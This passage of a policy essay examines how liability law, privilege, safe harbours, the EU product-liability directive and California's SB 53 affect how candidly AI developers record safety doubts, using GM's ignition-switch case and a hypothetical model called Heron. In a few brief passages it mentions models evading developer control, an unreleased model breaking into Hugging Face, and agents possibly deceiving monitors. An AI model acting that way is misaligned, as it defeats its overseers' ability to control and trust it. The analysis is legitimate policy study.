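A company can also keep its records but make them vaguer. In 2014 General Motors began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM had documented 13 deaths by then. *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (Automotive Fleet, 2017) reports an eventual toll of 124 deaths and 275 injuries. In a consent order with NHTSA (2014), the American road-safety regulator, GM admitted breaking the law on reporting defects and paid the maximum fine of $35 million.

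The order had a presentation attached, which GM had used in 2008 to train engineers in writing about vehicle problems. The Hill's *GM to staff* counted 69 discouraged words and phrases. They included "deathtrap", "widowmaker" and "rolling sarcophagus", along with "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen", as CNNMoney (2014) reported. The trainers told staff to imagine how they would react if a newspaper or television station reported their words.

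Some of this advice was good. The trainers offered a model sentence describing windscreen wipers that ran for three or four seconds and then quit for the next seven or eight minutes. That description is far more useful to an engineer than "deathtrap", and more sentences like it would improve any safety case.

But GM also discouraged ordinary technical words. It told engineers to write "issue, condition, matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", according to ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*. A manufacturer has to report what the law calls a safety-related "defect" to the regulator, and a reader can easily miss that duty in a memo that says a switch "does not perform to design". When NHTSA announced the fine, it criticised GM for discouraging words that engineers needed, including "dangerous" and "safety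 related".

Heron's tester could follow GM's rules by writing that Heron failed all ten attempts at each exercise and that nobody ran more attempts. That is accurate and easy to check, but it omits her opinion that Heron might succeed in a hundred attempts, which is the defeater a reviewer most needs to know about.

Viscusi thinks the fear of juries led GM to analyse safety less, as well as to change its vocabulary. In the 1970s and 1980s, all the big American carmakers analysed the costs and risks of their designs in detail, and juries and newspapers punished them for it. In 2014, the 315-page report that GM commissioned on its ignition switch mentioned no safety studies. It did describe the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done while knowing that nobody would do it.

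The order of events fits Viscusi's explanation, but a carmaker can neglect safety simply because recalls are expensive. Viscusi calls GM's behaviour "likely" a response to the earlier cases, while *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* uses the weaker phrase "may be attributable". The training slides are better evidence, but for the narrower claim that GM wanted its engineers to think about outside readers, including those in a lawsuit, when writing to one another.

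The careful wording didn't protect GM for long. It paid the fine and recalled 29 million vehicles for faulty switches and other defects. If its engineers had used plainer words, GM might have fixed the switch earlier, when the repair would have been cheaper and fewer people had died.

### What a candid analysis costs its author

The invented figures below show how a document can make a product safer but leave its developer worse off. Heron's developer can release the model after only the usual tests, or first commission a candid analysis that lists every weakness its staff can find. The analysis leads to some repairs, which make an accident less likely. But if an accident still happens, a jury is more likely to find the developer liable and may add punitive damages.

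| | Chance of an accident | Chance of being held liable for it | Damages | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a candid analysis | 2% | 40% | $500 million | $4 million |
| With a candid analysis | 1.5% | 70% | $1,000 million | $10.5 million |

The expected cost is the three other figures multiplied together. The analysis prevents a quarter of the accidents but raises the developer's expected cost by $6.5 million. To break even, the developer would have to cut the chance of an accident to about 0.57%, because 0.57% × 70% × $1,000 million is roughly $4 million. The analysis would have to prevent more than 70% of the accidents, which would be hard for any document to do.

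Even with no punitive damages, the developer would be slightly worse off after the analysis, although other people would be safer. With damages of $500 million in both cases, its expected cost after the analysis is $5.25 million. If each accident does $500 million of harm, the expected harm to everyone falls from $10 million to $7.5 million.

But damages are only part of what an accident costs a developer, which may also lose customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators. The analysis cuts the chance of an accident by half a percentage point, so it would pay for itself if these other losses came to at least $1.3 billion per accident. Losses that large are plausible for a company with many billions of dollars in yearly revenue, but less so for a small one. A large developer might therefore decide to write candidly even if its lawyers are right about juries.

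But the lawyer who advises against an email and the executive who worries about customers are different people. A lawyer who lets a damaging document through may be blamed for a verdict, but will get no credit if a paragraph they left in prevents an accident, because nobody will know that it did.

### How much do we know about AI developers?

There is very little direct evidence that AI developers write less in their safety documents because they fear lawsuits. Casper et al. cite none. Good evidence would be an instruction like GM's list, successive drafts showing that a doubt disappeared after a lawyer read them, or testimony from a former employee that staff had stopped writing their doubts down.

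Developers have reason to worry about what a court might read. By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts were unlikely to hold AI makers liable without proof of fault. Plaintiffs would have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Internal safety documents are an obvious place to look for evidence of such negligence.

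More than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face break-in. A company that destroys evidence after such a request faces serious legal trouble, so it can safely limit its written record only by influencing what its staff write before anything goes wrong. Outsiders have almost no chance of observing that influence.

Employees at AI companies sometimes put serious warnings in writing. In April 2023 OpenAI told its staff about a breach by a hacker but did not tell the public or the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, then sent the board a memo saying the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. The company said the memo was not the reason, and The Information reported that OpenAI had accused him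 of leaking to journalists.

His memo shows that at least one person at these companies put a warning in writing, but we can't tell from one memo how many other warnings went unwritten. An employee who reads about the dismissal may also keep quiet because she fears for her job, without thinking about discovery at all.

OpenAI's guidelines for training runs are a stronger reason to doubt that the risk of a lawsuit makes developers write less. The guidelines call for written dissents, which would be among the most useful documents for someone suing the company, and OpenAI published the guidelines while it was already defending a dozen lawsuits. Either the company thinks the records are worth the legal risk, or it expects them to help its defence.

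### Good records as a defence

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's legal risk. They recommend that developers write a safety case for each major release and describe in it any unexpected abilities they discovered during training.

Part of their argument is about how American courts decide what counts as reasonable care. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat company at fault for sending out tugs without working radio receivers. Few tugs had them at the time, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues conclude that an AI developer can't defend itself by showing that other companies are just as careless. A court may compare its practices with a voluntary standard, such as the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.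 The suggestions published with that framework include a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risks. A developer can produce such a plan in court if it has written one, and may otherwise have trouble explaining why it didn't.

If that is right, staying silent is also risky. Heron's developer might avoid having the tester's email on file, but then have to admit that it has no record of anyone considering how many attempts were enough. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could infer fault from a self-driving car running a red light, without examining its software. After an accident that obvious, a company that kept no records would have nothing to offer in response.

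The best evidence in the paper comes from civil nuclear power. Decker and Rauhut consulted judges, attorneys and insurers about how companies document their management of risk. According to Kierans and colleagues, these professionals confirmed that comprehensive records can significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make it easier to get insurance and finance. Their view deserves some weight, since insurers lose money if they misjudge liability. But it is evidence of what professionals expect, not a comparison of verdicts. Decker and Rauhut also don't seem to have consulted jurors, and Viscusi's experiments found that judges and jurors differ in this very area.

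Nuclear operators also have to keep safety records by law, so a court would not treat a warning in the file as unusual. An AI developer that writes more than its competitors has no such protection. Its public promises can also be used against it. Kierans and colleagues say that when a company acknowledges catastrophic risks and commits to a standard, it strengthens the argument that reasonable care requires that standard. A developer that keeps its promises can use them as a defence, but if it falls short, they become evidence against it.

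The two sides are mostly describing different records. Casper and his co-authors are thinking of a warning that nobody answered, while Kierans and colleagues are thinking of a file in which somebody found a problem and dealt with it. Suppose a jury reads the candid analysis of Heron as proof of care. The chance of an accident stays at 1.5% and the damages at $500 million, but the chance of being held liable for one falls to 20%. The expected cost is then $1.5 million, compared with $4 million without any analysis.

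The developer has to decide whether to commission the analysis before it knows how a jury would read it. With these figures, it would need to be at least 72% sure of the favourable reading for the analysis to be worth commissioning. It could improve those odds if it answered the tester's email, either by running the hundred attempts or by recording why ten were enough. With two weeks until the launch, it may be unable to do either, and would then have to delay the release or launch with an unanswered warning in its files.

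## Which liability rules lead to fuller records?

Heron's developer would expect to lose money on a candid analysis because a jury might punish it for what the analysis reveals. Lawmakers and judges can change that by keeping the analysis out of court, giving immunity to developers that publish certain documents, or penalising developers that have no records. American law already keeps some documents out of court through privilege, so there is some evidence of how companies behave when they rely on it.

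### Sending the work through a lawyer

Two American rules can protect an internal document from disclosure. Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, can extend to an expert the lawyer hires to help give that advice. Work-product immunity covers documents a company produces because it reasonably expects a lawsuit. A company that has just had an accident can try to qualify for both by having a lawyer hire the investigators, define their task and receive their findings.

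*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how legal privilege affects the written record after a cyberattack. It draws on 69 interviews, held between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, the technical experts who work out how an intruder got in. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

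Several lawyers became more cautious after 2020, when a federal court refused to treat an investigator's report on a breach at the bank Capital One as privileged. One of them estimated that there were written reports in 75% of his cases before the ruling and in no more than 25% afterwards. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that lawyers respond to the legal rule as well as to habit.

When the lawyers did allow a report, they edited it heavily. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable.

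Lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. One described a client who receives nine, carries out three, and then suffers another attack that one of the other six would have stopped. Many lawyers thought oral advice was enough. The investigators mostly disagreed, and one said he would not read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. Without a document, a company's technical staff also find it harder to persuade their managers to pay for repairs. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company had behaved well, so the worst failures were the least likely to be documented.

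Schwarcz and his co-authors acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common these practices are or prove what causes them. They did not interview companies' own general counsels, and they took notes because recording made people uncomfortable. They sent a summary of their findings to everyone they interviewed, and the response was mostly positive. *Lessons Lost*, a companion paper by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, added an online workshop to check the findings. The number of later attacks that a written report would have prevented remains unknown.

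A safety case is more like the security tests that companies run before an attack than an investigation afterwards, and privilege rarely covers those tests. After a breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera tried to withhold audits of its technology from 2013 and 2014. The court said the audits were a normal part of running the business and that putting a lawyer in charge of them made no difference. A claim of privilege is more likely to succeed if a company hires a consultant solely to help its lawyer decide whether the company is complying with a particular standard.

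Some lawyers nevertheless advise AI developers to have counsel commission red-teaming so that it is privileged. Under the reasoning in the Premera case, privilege probably would not cover any test the developer needs anyway to decide whether to release a model. A lawyer's memo on whether Heron's tests satisfy a statute might well be privileged, but the tests would not be.

Lawyers who could not rely on privilege for these earlier tests often softened the results. One told a security team to leave a damning assessment in draft. Still, most of the people in the study thought weak privilege was unlikely to stop companies from testing, because they gained so much from it. This counts against the strongest version of the worry about AI, that developers will avoid looking for dangers at all; they are more likely to run the tests and tone down the reports.

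### Why a privileged safety case is hard to use

A safety case needs critical readers, but a company can lose attorney-client privilege by showing a document to any outsider. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, some courts have suggested that it can also lose the privilege by showing the document to employees who do not need it to manage the company's legal affairs. Work-product immunity is harder to lose, because it usually survives unless the company shares the document with an opponent. American courts disagree about whether a company that gives a document to a regulator can still withhold it from private plaintiffs.

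If Heron's developer manages to make its candid analysis privileged and then asks an outside assessor to check it, the water company can argue that the developer has given up the privilege. To avoid this argument, the developer would have to do without the independent reviewer that a good safety case needs. Anthropic's footnote about withholding material from its outside reviewers makes more sense given this risk, although withholding material still weakens the review.

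Relying on privilege is also risky, because a court decides whether it applies only after the accident. If the analysis stays secret, and the chance of liability and the damages are the same as if the developer had never written it, the expected cost is $3 million (a 1.5% chance of an accident, times a 40% chance of liability, times $500 million in damages). If the court orders the developer to hand the analysis over, the expected cost is $10.5 million, as before. The developer would need to be about 87% sure of keeping the privilege to expect to pay less than the $4 million it would with no analysis.

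That assumes the secret analysis prevents as many accidents as an open one. If fewer engineers see it and the chance of an accident falls only to 1.8%, the developer would need to be about 96% sure. Few lawyers would promise that much certainty for tests done before an accident.

### OpenAI's messages about pirated books

A copyright case in New York shows how judges apply these rules to an AI developer. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis, and the company used them to train two of its early models. It deleted the books in mid-2022. Authors who sued OpenAI wanted to know why, because courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement.

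OpenAI withheld a long Slack exchange about the deletion. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce it in October 2025. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025) quotes her finding that most of the messages contained no request for legal advice. Lawyers were in the channel, but one of them did nothing there except change its name from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". She also rejected OpenAI's claims over most of the other disputed documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

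In November she went further and ordered OpenAI to hand over communications with its lawyers about the deletion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported her view that they were probably relevant to whether the infringement was wilful. The district judge set this order aside on 6 February in *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026).

OpenAI had told the authors that it deleted the books because it was no longer using them. Judge Wang thought that the company had given up privilege over its reasons for deleting them by saying this. Judge Stein disagreed, because the statement did not reveal any legal advice. Similarly, Heron's developer could tell the water company that its testers made ten attempts at each exercise without revealing its lawyer's advice about that number. It could not withhold the number on the ground that a lawyer had discussed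 it.

OpenAI also had to give up a defence, telling the court that it would not argue it believed its conduct was lawful. Stein explained that a company that relies on such a belief gives the other side access to its lawyers' advice. OpenAI could still deny that it acted wilfully and argue from other facts.

A developer cannot show the jury the favourable parts of a privileged analysis and withhold the rest, which weakens privilege as a way of protecting safety work. Kierans and colleagues expect thorough records to help a responsible developer in court, but the developer has to choose between keeping its analysis confidential and using it as a defence. It may have to organise the work around that choice long before it knows which would be more useful.

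Staff can also lose protection through the tools they use. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same federal district, ruled on a defendant's written exchanges with the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) reports that he found them unprivileged because they were not confidential, and that they were not work product because no lawyer had directed them. A tester who uses a similar service to draft her worries about Heron may create a second copy that the water company can read.

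### Reports that stay out of court

Some industries protect candid reports without involving a lawyer. American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing a report. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets a few other conditions. The program does not cover accidents or crimes.

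Airlines have their own version, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the company and the regulator review employees' reports, usually with a union. Federal law restricts what the regulator can release, but it does not clearly stop a court from ordering the airline to hand over a report. A federal court in Florida gave such reports limited protection after an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, but a federal court in Kentucky refused to protect them after a Comair jet crashed at Lexington in 2006.

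Hospitals have stronger protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to a patient safety organisation, which collects such analyses from many hospitals. With narrow exceptions, nobody can then obtain that analysis in a lawsuit or use it as evidence. The patient's medical record and the hospital's other original records remain available, so a hospital cannot hide a record by sending a copy to the organisation. In 2017 Florida's highest court held that the Act did not protect incident reports that state law already required hospitals to keep.

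If AI developers had a similar law, Heron's tester could write in a protected analysis that ten attempts were too few. The developer could discuss her reasons with other developers that run the same exercises. The water company could still get the test logs and pay an expert to try a hundred attempts. But it would have more trouble proving that the manager knew about the danger, so it would be less likely to win punitive damages, even from a manager who deserved them.

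Aviation's scheme has attracted well over a million reports, but we can't infer from that how many a similar law would produce from AI companies. A pilot who reports is personally protected from a penalty. A law modelled on the hospital Act would protect the developer's document and remove its lawyer's reason for discouraging the tester, but the tester might still worry about what her manager thinks of her.

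Lawmakers have taken small steps in this direction for cyberattacks. Schwarcz and colleagues describe a 2015 law that lets companies share information with certain organisations without giving up any privilege they already had. A 2022 law gives the same protection to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, when they make required reports to the federal government.

Schwarcz and his co-authors propose making investigations of cyberattacks confidential, whether or not a lawyer is involved, and requiring disclosure of specified technical evidence and analysis. This would let investigators write recommendations again while still giving others the technical information. For AI, lawmakers would have to decide which parts of a safety case developers must disclose. A developer allowed to classify its whole safety case as confidential could hide the claims that the public and the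 courts most need to check.

### Immunity in exchange for documents

A safe harbour directly rewards developers for documenting their products. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), would protect a developer from civil liability for its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, uses the product to serve a client. The developer would first have to publish a model card describing the training data, tests, limitations and safeguards. It would also have to publish the model's specification, including the hidden instructions that shape its behaviour.

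The immunity would be conditional and limited. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and ways the product can fail. After discovering a new and material failure, it would have 30 days to update its documents, and it could lose the immunity if a missed update led to harm. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2025) quotes the sponsor as denying that the bill creates "blanket immunity".

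These rules would probably produce fuller public documents than today's system cards. But the 30-day period starts when the developer "discovers" a failure, which gives a developer that would rather not update its documents some reason to stop testing early. The bill also calls for descriptions rather than an argument that the product is safe, so a developer could meet every condition without setting an acceptance criterion or answering any defeaters.

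The immunity would not protect Heron's developer from the water company's lawsuit, because the man who used Heron was a criminal and not a professional with a client. It might protect the developer if a licensed engineer had relied on Heron to design a pump that then burst. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026.

California considered a broader exchange. In March 2025, its bill SB 813 offered developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified their AI model and the certificate was in force when the harm occurred. The defence covered everything except intentional misconduct. Developers would have had to report detected risks, incidents and their efforts to reduce risks to the certifying body, and these reports could have produced a substantial written record.

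The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), argued that immunity gives people less reason to act carefully and leaves the injured to bear losses they did not cause. It noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, and that each applicant would audit its own independence from the industry. The state's attorney general could approve an applicant's plan but not change it. Businesses and trial lawyers, who rarely agree about liability, both opposed the bill.

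The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 without the defence. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows one of the identified standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, and nobody is liable solely for failing to meet one of the standards. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also calls the framework voluntary.

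So Heron's developer could tell a jury that it had passed an audit, and the water company could answer that the auditor had missed the problem with the ten attempts. An audit might help the developer's defence a little, but it could not end the case. That gives the developer a modest reason to commission an audit and a stronger reason to make sure it is thorough. The state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for auditors, so nobody will be able to observe the effect for some time.

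Weil and Arnold (2025) had argued for roughly this result in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, speaking for themselves and not for their employer, the Institute for Law & AI. They pointed out that a company can already use good practices as evidence of reasonable care. If a legislature grants immunity for publishing documents or passing an outside evaluation, they said, the company loses most of its incentive to take precautions the law does not list. They thought this especially risky for AI because nobody yet knows how large the dangers are or which precautions work.

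A serious objection to any safe harbour that depends on documents alone is that the developer would publish more but might learn less about the risks. Suppose Heron's developer gets complete immunity by publishing a model card. Its expected liability falls to zero whether the chance of an accident is 2% or 1.5%, so it no longer has a legal reason to commission the candid analysis, even though the analysis would still make other people safer.

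Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) warn in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that greater liability for AI companies could bring in lawyers to shield information, as it did after cyberattacks, without making the systems much safer. Cyber insurers mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so companies got little reward for better security. Insurers also struggled to learn which precautions worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied sometimes did not want anyone to record which ones had been in place.

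Cyber insurers' experience is a reason not to rely too much on the nuclear industry, where insurers told researchers that good records lower a company's liability. Nuclear insurers can inspect a fairly small number of similar plants, but AI insurers may end up closer to cyber insurers, who use long questionnaires and have little idea what the answers mean. Weil and Arnold's objection to immunity still stands, though, because a developer that cannot lose a lawsuit has even less reason to show an insurer what it knows.

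### Penalties for missing evidence

American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic records are lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep them for a lawsuit it could foresee, and they can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can also tell the jury to assume the lost records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party, but only after finding that it meant to deprive its opponent of them.

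If Heron's manager deleted the tester's email the day after the break-in, the developer would be in serious legal trouble. If its system had automatically deleted the email months earlier, before anyone expected a lawsuit, it probably would not be. If the tester had never written the email, there would have been nothing to preserve. The rule therefore protects records that exist when a dispute begins, but it gives a cautious company no reason to create records and some reason to delete them early.

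The authors suing OpenAI made a related argument that OpenAI had destroyed evidence by deleting the books at a time of "substantial legal uncertainty", and should therefore lose its privilege. Stein agreed with Judge Wang that they had not alleged enough facts to support this. OpenAI had also recovered versions of the collections, though the authors say these are incomplete.

European law will soon put more pressure on companies that withhold evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the 1985 rules on defective products. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Under Article 9, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. Under Article 10, if the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless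 the company proves otherwise.

The directive treats software as a product, even when it is supplied over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) lists the main exceptions, including free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Heron's water company could not, but a resident made ill by the contaminated or missing water might. The resident would still have to persuade a court that a model which helps a criminal is defective.

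The directive also doesn't help someone whose AI agent wastes their savings, because it covers harm to people but not lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). It does cover medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal data, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains.

Claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a connection between the two, but not that the company was careless. This rule may matter as much for record-keeping as the penalty for withholding evidence. Under the directive, the developer can be liable whether or not it knew of the danger, so having the tester's email on file adds less to its legal risk than it would in an American negligence case. The email can still help to prove the defect, and it could undermine a defence that nobody could have discovered the problem at the time.

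Germany's new law shows how the disclosure rules will work. The law firm A&O Shearman explains in *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) that a court can require a company to create a document by compiling information it already has. Heron's developer might have to produce a table of every exercise and the number of attempts, even if its staff never made one. A court can also order other parties, such as software suppliers, to disclose what they hold. Companies can ask the court to protect their trade secrets, and disclosure must be proportionate.

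But if the tester never wrote down her doubt, the developer can comply fully with the order without revealing it, and so avoid the presumption of defect. The directive also allows a court to presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove one, provided that a defect is likely. This puts some pressure on developers with thin records, who will struggle to prove that their models were safe, but the pressure is weaker and less predictable than that of a rule specifying which records they must keep.

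Lawyers are already giving European companies different advice from what American investigators described. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises Irish medical companies to preserve evidence about safety and decision-making and make sure they can find it quickly. The breach lawyers in the American study often wanted less written down. The comparison is suggestive, but a law firm's bulletin shows only what the firm recommends, and preserving records is easier than persuading staff to write candid ones.

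The rules will also arrive at different times in different countries. Germany published its law in October 2026, but Ireland had not published a draft by early December. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Spain as still at an early stage. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products but does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

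### What each rule would cost Heron's developer

The invented figures for Heron show how much each change would matter. The candid analysis still reduces the chance of an accident from 2% to 1.5%. Unless the table gives different figures, the analysis also raises the chance of liability from 40% to 70% and the damages from $500 million to $1 billion.

| Rule | Expected cost without the analysis | Expected cost with the analysis | Cheaper choice |
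|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $4 million | $10.5 million | Not writing |
| Missing records raise the chance of liability to 90% | $9 million | $10.5 million | Not writing |
| The analysis no longer doubles the damages | $4 million | $5.25 million | Not writing |
| Both of these changes | $9 million | $5.25 million | Writing |
| Courts cannot see the analysis, so liability and damages stay as they are without it | $4 million | $3 million | Writing |
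| Liability without fault, with a 70% chance and $500 million in damages either way | $7 million | $5.25 million | Writing |

In this example, the developer saves money by writing the analysis only if the law removes the extra damages and missing records raise the chance of liability above 52.5%. If the extra damages remain, the developer would expect to pay $10.5 million with the analysis, but only $10 million without records, even if it were certain to be held liable.

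An American legislature could produce that combination by stopping plaintiffs from using a candid safety analysis to obtain punitive damages, while letting them use it to prove negligence. The water company would still have the tester's email and could still recover its losses. However, a developer that read the warning and ignored it would pay no more than one that honestly missed the problem. A legislature could limit the protection to developers that responded to the warnings in their files, but courts would have to decide what counts as a response.

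The 90% figure also holds only if a court can tell when a record is missing. If Heron's developer has a policy to record how many attempts its testers make and why that number is enough, the water company can show that the record is missing from the file. If no policy or law calls for such a record, the developer can say it never had a reason to write one, and the jury may believe it.

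## What must developers write and disclose under current law?

California's main AI safety law requires large developers to publish a safety policy and a report on each new model, and to send the state some summaries that the public never sees. It does not require Heron's developer to record how many attempts its testers made at each exercise, or why that number was enough. New York, Illinois and the European Union have their own laws on the subject, and several proposals would go further.

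### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a single model, or have started training one and intend to use that many. Later rounds of training count towards the total. Many of the duties, and all of the fines, apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

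The act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

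Heron's main danger probably falls outside this definition. The man who broke into the water company directed the attack himself, and expert-level help to a human counts only if it is help with one of those weapons. Even if the damage had passed $1 billion, the developer could have published everything SB 53 requires without mentioning the ten attempts. The definition might cover an attack that Heron carried out entirely alone after a single instruction.

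A large developer must write, publish and follow a company-wide safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reducing risks, using outside evaluators, protecting unreleased models from theft and responding to incidents. Another of the ten is the risk that a model used inside the company evades human oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

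Developers largely decide what these documents contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), noted that the bill set no particular standards for them and simply required developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Once a large developer has published a commitment, though, breaking it violates the act. A company that promises a hundred attempts at each exercise and makes only ten therefore runs a much greater risk of a fine than one that promises only "appropriate testing."

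The act's other public document is the transparency report, which covers a particular model. A frontier developer must publish one by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put this in a system card, so a company that already publishes detailed system cards may have little to add.

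### What goes to the state but not to the public

The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and a developer does not have to publish a transparency report on a model it hasn't released. But SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office must limit access to staff who need the information. Because the office receives only the summary, it may have trouble telling a thorough assessment from a thin one.

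The act exempts these summaries, incident reports and reports from employees from the California Public Records Act, under which people can request documents from state agencies. The exemption stops a journalist or competitor from getting them from the state, but it does not make the developer's own copy privileged. The act also leaves existing legal remedies in place, so someone suing the developer could still ask for the summary and the assessment behind it in discovery. Hospitals have much stronger protection for the analyses they send to patient safety organisations.

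Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: death or injury resulting from stolen model files, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

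CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the bar for reporting as high and mentioned only deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have happened, leaving out the fourth kind of incident. That kind might cover some of what OpenAI's agents did in July if they deceived the company's monitors, since OpenAI was testing their hacking skills rather than their honesty. But OpenAI's lawyers could dispute at length whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the act doesn't require a developer to report an incident it decides doesn't qualify.

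### Redactions, omissions and false statements

A developer can redact a published document to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Avoiding embarrassment or a lawsuit is not a permitted reason. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

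However, these rules apply only to what the author included in the document. Because the transparency report needs only summaries, Heron's developer could leave out the tester's doubt altogether, and readers would see no redaction to indicate that anything was missing.

The ban on false statements covers some of these omissions. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Suppose Heron's exercises had tested for help with biological weapons, and the developer announced that they had ruled out any serious danger. The act excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but the tester's email would make that defense hard to claim. Even accurate scores might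 be misleading if the developer knew of a serious flaw in the test and did not disclose it.

The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can reach $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company that could face the penalty, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in yearly revenue must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the act sets no fine if it doesn't.

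The tester has another option if her manager ignores her. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. A warning her manager ignored could then reach the board in writing. Again, this helps the tester only if the danger she describes fits the act's definition.

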